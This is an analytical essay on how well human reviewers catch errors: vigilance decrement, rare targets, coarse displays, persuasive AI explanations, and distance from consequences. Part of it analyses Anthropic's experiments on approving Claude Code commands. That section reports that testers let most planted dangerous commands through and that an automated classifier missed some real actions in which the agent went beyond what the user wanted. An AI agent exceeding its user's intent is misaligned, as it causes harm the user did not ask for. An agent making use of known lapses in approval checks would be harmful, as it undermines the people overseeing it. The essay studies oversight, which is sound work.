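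People may also stop looking for a while, and these lapses can look like both a loss of discrimination and a change in criterion. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of bad invoices and stops 20% of good ones when she is paying attention, but her mind wanders for a quarter of the day and she approves everything during that time. Over the whole day, her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 15%. Her d′ appears to have fallen from 1.68 to 1.29 and her criterion to have risen from 0 to 0.39, although neither changed while she was looking. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the most recent studies they reviewed support lapses and criterion changes more consistently than a loss of discrimination.

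Reminding the clerk how much a forgery costs would do little about the quarter of the day when she isn't reading.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed signal harms nobody. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). They analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. The specialists chose their own pace and breaks.

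The specialists' cancer detection did not measurably fall as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Most women recalled don't have cancer, so this meant fewer false alarms. In signal-detection terms, their criterion became stricter, meaning they needed stronger evidence to recall a woman, but d′, a measure of how well they could tell cancer from non-cancer, showed no corresponding change.

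Differences between early and late cases probably don't explain why specialists became faster and recalled fewer women during a session. In part of the data, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both showed this pattern. But the analysis can't exclude a modest decline in cancer detection. The estimated odds ratio for detection was 0.998 for every five further cases, with a confidence interval that reached down to 0.994. Over 200 cases, the lower figure would compound to a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a cancer.

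Control over pace may explain much of the contrast with Mackworth's observers. A double jump lasts only a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist decides, and she can stop when she is tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a study in which baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour but could choose to take a break detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. Neither study varied control over pace alone, and the cancer specialists also have more training and more at stake than Mackworth's volunteers.

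A clerk who is "on the loop" watches payments go out and has to stop the bad ones in time, which puts her in much the same position as Mackworth's observers. If she is instead "in the loop" and has to approve each payment before it goes out, her position is closer to that of the mammogram readers, provided she has no quota to meet.

### Rare errors

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time can miss errors because they are rare. In an experiment with artificial baggage scans, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

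*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) with one in which they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

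The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Few reviewers get such immediate feedback, so many laboratory studies probably overstate the shift in real workplaces. Time limits did not reliably change the size of the shift, although experiments with short limits often use simpler images.

Becoming more reluctant to stop cases when bad ones are rare is partly what an ideal decider would do. If p is the share of bad cases, the criterion with the lowest expected loss is:

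c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

For the clerk with a d′ of 1.68, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If one invoice in 11 is bad, her best criterion is 0, and she misses 20% of the bad ones. If the software improves so that only one in 100 is bad, her best criterion rises to 1.36, and she misses 70%. She should accept the higher miss rate because catching more bad invoices would hold up too many honest suppliers.

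The clerk misses about 18 bad invoices per 1,000 with the old software and 7 with the new. The better software has reduced the damage, but she now catches a much smaller share of the errors that remain. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, her best criterion when 1% of invoices are bad is almost exactly 0, and drifting to 1.36 is a serious mistake. The low-prevalence effect is therefore most worrying where errors are rare and very expensive.

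People can be more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare, even if other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so a stricter criterion may not explain the whole gap. A clerk who is used to duplicate invoices could similarly overlook a new type of fraud.

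Some misses have simpler causes. When most answers are "nothing there", people get used to giving that answer and press the button too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell sharply when people could correct a response they had just made. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and linked the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, long watches and rare targets both cause misses partly by letting attention drift.

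An undo button or a short delay before a payment leaves the office would catch hasty clicks with few drawbacks. Making everyone work more slowly is less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

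### One dangerous command among many

Programmers who use AI agents now do this kind of checking all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two kinds of check. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment, and in each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, but the firm recorded each tester's answer.

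The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The automated check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second check behind the software would have raised the share stopped from 89% to just under 90%. This counts against the idea that people and software each catch what the other misses, at least when the person's job is to answer a stream of routine requests.

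Imposed speed may not have played a part, since Anthropic mentions no deadline, but the other two mechanisms could have. Dangerous commands were extremely rare, with only one planted in each session, which might contain dozens of requests. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore compares different testers. It looks like a vigilance decrement, but those who had answered 50 requests before the command appeared may have clicked quickly from the start.

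The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and nobody would have lost any data if they had approved the deletion of a database. They knew they were taking part in a study, which might have made them more careful, but they had no reason to think it measured safety. A programmer working on her own company's systems has more to lose and knows better which files matter.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers stopped harmless commands. Without that number, nobody can tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had become reluctant to refuse anything. If they stopped 3% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor. If they stopped only 0.5%, it was about 1.5, not far below the clerk's in March, and they missed dangerous commands mostly because their criterion for stopping one was very strict.

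Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports the automated check's false-alarm rate. In that earlier test, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's own staff. If that figure still holds for the newer version, the check did not reach its high detection rate simply by blocking a lot of commands. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do stop some dangerous commands.

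Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the experiment but is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign of habit. But most commands are harmless, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, and this contrast makes habit a more likely explanation, though users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

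Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity tested.

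These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the rate of harm in all sessions could be different. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, because auto mode runs for longer and does more that looks unusual. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The real proportions of flagged sessions may be very different, but we can't compare the overall rates of harm without them.

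Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic had advised them that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work where a mistake could do serious damage. A higher rate of serious harm in those sessions would then be weak evidence about how well people check.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in letting it work longer without interruption. Independent researchers could settle much of the doubt by repeating the experiment on programmers' own projects, placing the planted command at random and counting the harmless commands refused. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that people tire of confirming things and stop paying attention. He also notes that the automated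 check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it. If programmers with real code at risk stopped three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still stop only 41%. The experiment is good evidence that a long series of approval requests is a weak safeguard. It doesn't show how well people review a few important actions when they have time to look into each.

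### When the machine points out the faults

In Anthropic's experiment, the software requested approval and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Other systems point reviewers to possible faults, which may help them notice faults but may also lead them to accept findings they would have rejected on their own.

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at an advertising-technology company that uses AI to make 15-second video advertisements from product listings. The videos often get the product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. AI "judges" compare each scene with the catalogue photographs and list possible faults. A reviewer must accept or reject each one, so she can't let a fault through by ignoring it.

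Five reviewers went through 120 advertisements in this way and accepted 75% of the findings about products. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing any AI output, only 26 of the 56 scenes flagged by the product judge were really faulty, a precision of 0.46. So the reviewers seem to have accepted many false findings.

But precision depends on how common faults are, and Agarwaal and colleagues warn that the two figures need not conflict. The judge flagged 47% of the labelled scenes and 70% of the scenes in the main review. On the labelled set, it caught 26 of 29 faulty scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 sound ones. If those rates also held in the main review, about 65% of its scenes must have been faulty for the judge to flag 70%, and its precision there would have been about 84%. Accepting 75% of the findings would then look slightly too sceptical. If the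 judge instead had a higher false-alarm rate on the new advertisements, the reviewers trusted it too much. Nobody labelled those scenes independently, so the study can't show which happened.

Seeing the AI's findings changed what reviewers reported. On 60 of the advertisements, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the findings. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without the findings marked 26% of scenes on average. One of them had marked 57% with the findings and marked 19% without.

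Reviews took longer with the AI's help (a median of 4.1 minutes, compared with 2.9 without it) because reviewers had a list of findings to answer. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the extra faults they marked. Reviewers without the findings who spent at least 4.1 minutes marked only 35% of scenes, while most reviewers who had the findings marked 65% on the same advertisements.

The reviewer who worked both with and without the findings also showed a small sign of fading attention. Without them, this person marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the figures for the same advertisements were 61%, 50% and 59%. Having to respond to each finding may help a tired reviewer keep checking, or the reviewer may just keep agreeing with the findings. This was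 one person, who did the reviews without findings second and may have been bored by advertisements seen two weeks before.

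## Abstraction: deciding from scores, summaries and displays

Suppose a bank's loan officer sees only an applicant's credit score, which is 640. Taking an hour to decide instead of five seconds gives her no more information about the applicant.

An abstraction is a many-to-one map f from cases to displays. It does no harm to a decision as long as cases that look the same call for the same action. In symbols, whenever f(x) = f(y), the best action for case x is also the best action for case y. Whether that holds depends on the decision. The London Underground map distorts the distances between stations, which costs nothing to a passenger deciding where to change trains but can mislead one deciding whether to walk. (Abstraction here is a feature of the display, whereas construal-level theory concerns how abstractly people think about remote events.)

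### A hundred applicants with the same score

Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same score, and 80 of them will repay while 20 will not. An officer who has only the score must apply the same rule to all of them. If she approves each applicant with probability q, she can expect to be right in 80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q cases. The most she can expect is 80, by approving everyone, and more time to think would not raise that number.

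Giving officers more time reduces errors caused by haste, but not errors caused by deciding from a summary on a screen. A manager who doesn't know which kind she is dealing with can give some officers more time with the same screen, and others the full file with the same time. If only the full file reduces the errors, the summary is causing them.

The harm from a coarse display also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a bank earns 1 unit when a loan is repaid and loses 3 when the borrower defaults. The bank then adds a field to the screen showing whether the applicant has kept the same job for two years. Of the 100 applicants, 70 have, and 64 of those will repay. Of the other 30, only 16 will.

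| What the officer sees | Most profitable policy | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Approve all 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Score and job history | Approve the 70 | 78 | 46 |
| Who will repay | Approve the 80 | 100 | 80 |

The extra field more than doubles the profit, although an officer who uses it well makes two more mistakes. It helps because it separates two groups that she should treat differently, while a field that never changes her decision only gives her more to read.

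A display can lower decision quality by leaving out information, emphasizing the wrong part of it, or presenting a doubtful conclusion in fluent text. Leaving out information lowers the best performance anyone could achieve using the screen alone, while misleading emphasis and fluent text can make people fall further short of it.

### Information left out

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct the steps during execution, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

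In one task the plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the instructions. The plan was the same whether the run would end well or badly, so being able to edit it didn't help. Of the people who could edit only the plan, 3% got the right result, compared with 6% of those who could change nothing. Of those who could correct only the steps, 23% succeeded. Seeing the faulty step gave them a chance to fix it, but most didn't.

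Programmers face a similar gap if they review only the code that an AI agent writes. An agent that opens a file of passwords may produce the same code as one that doesn't. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

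The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and some of those quick approvals were probably sensible, since many actions are harmless. But if a developer carelessly approves an action whose effects never appear in the code, reading the code carefully won't catch the mistake. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't. Those who knew of incidents may have used agents more, and so heard about more incidents and had more requests to answer.

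Test results are an even coarser abstraction, because a program that passes looks the same whether or not it fails in situations nobody thought to test. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. They found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code was hard to review.

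### Slow motion and judged intent

Slow-motion replay can make an act look more intentional, even when it shows the same frames and changes only how long each one stays on the screen. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) ran four experiments in which 1,610 people watched footage of a real murder or of violent contact in American football. Those who saw it in slow motion judged the act more intentional, partly because the person seemed to have had more time to act. Viewers kept this impression even when they knew how much time had really passed. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

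The researchers also simulated 1,000 juries of 12 from their results. *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016) reports that 39 of these juries would have voted unanimously to convict after watching the video at normal speed, and 150 after watching it in slow motion. The share of individual viewers ready to convict differed much less between the two speeds. If jurors decide independently, a jury votes unanimously to convict with probability p¹², where p is that share. The simulated figures then correspond to about 76% of viewers at normal speed and 85% in slow motion.

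Nobody knows for certain what the gunman intended, so the experiments can't show which speed gives the more accurate impression. Accuracy can be roughly measured in football, because experts can agree on the right punishment for a tackle. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, showed 60 tackles to 88 elite referees, each of whom saw half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. The referees agreed with an expert panel on 61% of tackles at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, which is not a significant difference.

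They were harsher in slow motion, however. It multiplied the odds of a more severe sanction by about 2.5. For a typical referee and tackle, the study's estimates imply that the chance of a red card rose from 6% to 13% where the panel had chosen yellow, and from 41% to 63% where the panel had chosen red. Spitz and colleagues recommend using only normal speed to judge the intent and danger of a tackle. Their own figures are less one-sided than that, since much of the added severity fell on tackles that the panel also thought deserved a red card. (The panel had access to both speeds, which may have made its own decisions harsher.)

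*Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no general bias from slow motion among 80 elite English officials, who judged 54% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed. Slow motion made them judge yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, widening the gap between the two.

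The clips were not quite equivalent, because each lasted six seconds and the normal-speed version therefore showed more of the build-up and aftermath, while the slow version concentrated on the contact. The officials also saw each incident twice, and they knew far more about what they were judging than the people who had watched the murder footage. The bias looks real for untrained viewers judging a single shocking act, but the two studies of referees don't show that it makes experts less accurate. Football's rule-makers advise using slow motion to judge facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of an offence. That seems an easy precaution to take, even if experts turn out not to need it.

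Video officials also direct a referee's attention by selecting which incidents the referee sees again. In *Psychology at the screen*, Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026) counted 250 occasions over four Premier League seasons when video officials advised the referee to look at the pitch-side monitor. Referees overturned the original decision 95% of the time. They may have deferred to the video officials, but the officials may also have selected incidents well, since the advice is meant for likely mistakes.

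### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The AI had to make its prediction before justifying it, so it argued for its wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

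The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. There was weaker evidence that the mildly persuasive explanation also made them follow it more often, and the extremely persuasive one seemed to put some people off.

In a choice between two answers, people can follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate, because following it helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The AI here was right about 70% of the time, so for accuracy to stay the same, reliance must rise more than twice as much on its wrong predictions as on its right ones, for example by 7 percentage points against 3. Marusich and colleagues analysed the two kinds of prediction separately and found that much of the increase came on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis in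 advance, so it needs repeating. They also used GPT-4o, a model that is now old, although explanations from newer models looked similar in their text analyses.

People were no better at judging whole plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. Three of the assistant's plans were flawed and three were sound. Participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the sound ones, by the study's measure of whether trust matched quality, for a d′ of roughly zero. The flawed plans were all for riskier tasks, which may have affected the comparison, but the risk should have made people more suspicious of them.

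One remedy is to show people how uncertain the AI is. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which doing so led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone. A prediction made with 55% confidence can read the same in prose as one made with 95%, unless the number is included.

### Displays that draw the relations

Control rooms offer some of the best examples of helpful abstraction. A traditional panel gives each sensor its own dial, and the operator has to work out how the readings fit together. In the late 1980s the engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente began to develop an alternative called ecological interface design. Its displays show the physical laws that govern a plant, such as the conservation of mass and energy, as shapes that change when something breaks the expected pattern.

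Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out. The tank should gain 4 litres a minute, but it gains only 1. Each reading looks normal, so an operator with three dials has to do the sum to notice that 3 litres a minute are missing. If the display draws the expected gain next to the actual one, she can see the difference at once.

The drawing makes the best possible score much easier to reach, but doesn't raise it, because the drawing contains no information that the dials lacked. For an operator deciding whether to look for a leak, the display could even show only the gap. Many combinations of inflow, outflow and gain produce a gap of 3 litres, but the right action is the same for all of them, so this reduction meets the condition for a harmless abstraction.

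Vicente and his colleagues tested the approach on a simulated plant with two reservoirs. People with the ecological display were better at detecting and diagnosing faults. Their advantage in routine operation was smaller or absent, so an operator who never meets an unfamiliar fault would gain little from the display.

Designers have to know the important relations beforehand for the approach to work, and a broken sensor can make a gap appear when there is no leak. An invoice screen could use the same idea, even though fraud doesn't follow physical laws. Three bars showing the quantities ordered, delivered and billed would let the clerk see immediately that a supplier had delivered 30 chairs but billed for 40.

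### Hard and soft information in lending

Economists divide what a bank knows about a borrower into hard and soft information. Hard information consists mostly of numbers, such as income, debts and missed payments, which mean much the same to a stranger as to the person who collected them. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by meeting borrowers and knowing the town, for example that a shopkeeper takes care to repay his debts. It loses much of its meaning when the loan officer turns it into a number for head office.

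A credit score leaves out soft information, which can be a serious loss with young firms that have few records. The economist Jeremy Stein has argued that a loan officer also has less reason to gather such information about a borrower if her superiors can't check it and may overrule her.

But a personal meeting also reveals a borrower's accent, clothes and family connections, which can sway a loan officer without telling her much about repayment. If a score ignores these details, applicants who deserve the same treatment look the same. A score can also be based on far more past loans than an officer could remember, and it doesn't change with the time of day or the day of the week.

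Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin estimated that adopting automated credit scoring raised a large American car-finance company's profits by about a thousand dollars per loan. Screening out risky borrowers and offering more generous loans to safer ones contributed similar amounts to the increase. Profits also became more alike across dealerships, which suggests that the score made up for poor local knowledge in some of them.

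That is strong evidence for the lender, but higher profits don't establish that scoring was fair to every borrower. The study also doesn't imply that soft information is worthless. A bank can use the score to decide clear cases and have its officers focus on applicants near the cut-off, where a conversation is most likely to change the decision.

### A court assistant that cites its sources

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the other side without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments from debt collectors each year. The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and have over a dozen legal requirements to check, in files that average about 55 pages.

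Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, and should have awarded less in 10%. They then built an AI assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied and gives the quotations or tables behind its answer. A program locates each quotation in the original file and discards any that it can't find. The reviewer can open the page and see the passage highlighted.

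They tested the assistant on 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with ten minutes at most for each case. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than those without it. Since accuracy without it was about 88%, this cut errors by nearly half. Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, errors about the balance of a debt fell by 62%.

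The students became more accurate because they distinguished the cases better, not because they approved them indiscriminately. With the assistant, they caught 89% of the cases with minor defects, compared with 86% without it, and wrongly rejected 18% of the others instead of 31%. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of case apart, rose from about 1.6 to 2.1. They also caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the collector had asked for too much money, while students working alone caught 11. By following the assistant, they sometimes made errors that students without it avoided, but they caught most of its mistakes.

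It is less clear how much of this was due to the citations. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, and the students who used it did only about one point better than it did. No group received the recommendations without the citations. The study also counted unfinished requirements as satisfied, which could have lowered the scores of the slower, unaided group more. Court staff have more practice than the students, but much less time.

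Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and others that tests the form of the help more directly. In it, 206 law students received either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting in the text. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time and brought no improvement. This is probably because careful readers still have to go back to the document after reading a summary, while highlighting shows them where to look in it.

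A citation lets a reviewer quickly confirm that a statement appears in the file, but it doesn't show whether another page contradicts it. If the assistant cites page 2 for the date of the last payment, and a bank statement on page 40 gives an earlier date, a reviewer who checks only the citation will miss the discrepancy.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands, which may mean, as Anthropic suggests, that they look harder at plans. Although a plan is more abstract, it may well be easier to review, because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants and she can compare it with her intentions. A single command is more detailed but harder to judge, because its danger may depend on which files are in a folder or which database is connected.

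But a rejected plan may have nothing wrong with it. In Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code, the option for turning a plan down reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes a plan but wants a different file name would also choose this option. If each revised plan counts as a new one and users eventually accept a version, a 39% rejection rate means about two requests for changes for every three accepted plans, which is an ordinary amount of discussion about how to do a job.

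Preferences matter less for single commands than for plans. Few people care which command lists the contents of a folder, and refusing one interrupts work already under way. An experiment that planted faults in plans, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, would help show whether users send plans back because they notice faults or because they want something different. It would help more if it also counted the sound plans that users sent back.

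People who are willing to change a plan don't always improve it. When He and colleagues let people edit plans, the average quality of the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Editing improved only one of the flawed plans, from 2.0 to about 2.3. The experimenters had set the tasks, so personal taste can't explain these edits the way it might explain a programmer's.

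Reviewing a plan, however carefully, does not show what the agent will do when it carries the plan out. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked the plan instead of the code because they assumed the agent would follow it. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan usually also switches the session to auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing the user reviews before the work is finished. If the agent then makes a mistake like the one with the travel itinerary, the user will have approved a good plan but will need another way to find out what happened.

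## Distance: remote consequences, delegation and responsibility

A loan officer can spend all afternoon reading an applicant's whole file and still never learn what happened after she turned the applicant down. Her decision affects a stranger in another town months later, and colleagues and software carry it out for her. If she approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank loses the money and her salary stays the same.

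A decision-maker can be distant from the result in space, in time, in social relation, in the number of steps in between and in who bears the consequences. These distances can vary independently. A football referee stands two metres from a tackle, but other people risk injury if he lets a dangerous player stay on. Someone choosing a pension is deciding about money she will receive in 40 years, but the money is her own. A programmer who leaves an AI agent to work through a hundred steps unsupervised still loses her own files if it deletes the wrong folder.

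Reducing one kind of distance may not reduce the others. If the invoice clerk moves her desk into the warehouse, she can see whether the chairs arrived, but she still loses nothing if she approves a forged invoice. Distance in time or in steps can delay or garble news of results, which makes it harder to learn from them. Distance might also worsen decisions by changing how people picture a case, how responsible they feel or what they stand to lose.

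### Does distance make people think abstractly?

According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about distant things. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory covers distance in time, space and social relation, and it counts unlikely events as distant too. It doesn't cover the number of steps between a decision and its outcome, or who bears the consequences.

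If the theory is right, a remote reviewer might think about "paying suppliers promptly" and overlook one altered digit in a bank account number.

In an influential early experiment, published in 1998, 32 people imagined doing 19 things either tomorrow or next year. For each, they chose between a concrete description and an abstract one, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, with a d of 0.92. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups, which is a different measure from d′. In a similar experiment in 2006, New York students imagined moving to a flat 3 miles or 3,000 miles away, and those who imagined the longer move chose the abstract description more often, with a d of 0.55.

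Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026) and added two with the same pattern, one for social distance and one for likelihood. In all, 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. A positive d in the table supports the theory.

| Distance | People | Original d | New d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
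| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | new design | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social relation | 2,926 | new design | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

If we pick one person at random from each group, a d of 0.92 means the one imagining the distant event gives the more abstract answers about 74% of the time. With a d of 0.08, this falls to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

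The result for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, because the abstract descriptions mostly sound more pleasant than the concrete ones, and people chose more pleasant descriptions for someone who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded, the effect vanished (d = 0.006).

Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, objecting that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some translations lost the original meaning. They also call the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness, and say that the checks on them didn't test what participants had read. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new experiment both show an effect of distance in time.

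In the replication, about 17% of participants could not correctly recall what they had been asked to imagine. Excluding them left the estimated effect of time at 0.08, but its interval then just included zero. The effects didn't vary detectably by language or country, and they were no larger in laboratories where people rated the distances as feeling greater.

The complaint about those ratings is stronger. The people who rated how far off "next year" felt had taken part in one of the other three experiments and saw the phrase on its own. The complaint about pleasantness is also fair, since adjusting for pleasantness raises the effect of time to 0.12. The two sides' disagreement about distance in time is therefore mostly about the size of the effect. Even 0.12 is small, and the reply's reanalysis and new experiment cover only time.

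Other replications have also weakened the case for construal level theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found no systematic effect of distance in time on how people judge right and wrong. It did find an effect of social distance, consistent with an earlier claim that people judge strangers' misdeeds more harshly.

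The large replication used a single questionnaire about everyday actions, and participants made no decisions, so it does not settle whether distance changes decisions in some other way. Still, a manager whose remote reviewers keep missing details has little reason to blame the effect of distance on their thinking, and should first check whether the details appear on their screens.

### Milgram and the nearness of the victim

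A person can picture a case in full detail and still care less about it from far away. The best-known evidence comes from the obedience experiments that psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In one series, Milgram moved the learner closer to the volunteer across four versions of the experiment, with 40 volunteers in each.

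| Position of the learner | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, audible only when he pounded on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Next room, with his protests audible | 25 of 40 |
| Same room | 16 of 40 |
| Same room, with the volunteer forcing his hand onto a plate | 12 of 40 |

Obedience fell by 35 percentage points from the first row to the last. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 56 points, so it is fairly certain that obedience fell, but not by how much. Hearing the protests made almost no difference, and most of the fall came when the learner was in the room.

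Besides reducing the distance, that step let the volunteer see the learner suffer and let the learner see who was doing it. Milgram suggested several explanations, including that people find it easier to put a victim out of mind when they can't see him. He also thought that a volunteer and a learner in the same room can begin to form an alliance against the experimenter. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of physical distance.

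Milgram also varied how directly volunteers delivered the shocks. When another person worked the switch and the volunteer only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Distance from the experimenter reduced obedience. When he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers went to 450 volts.

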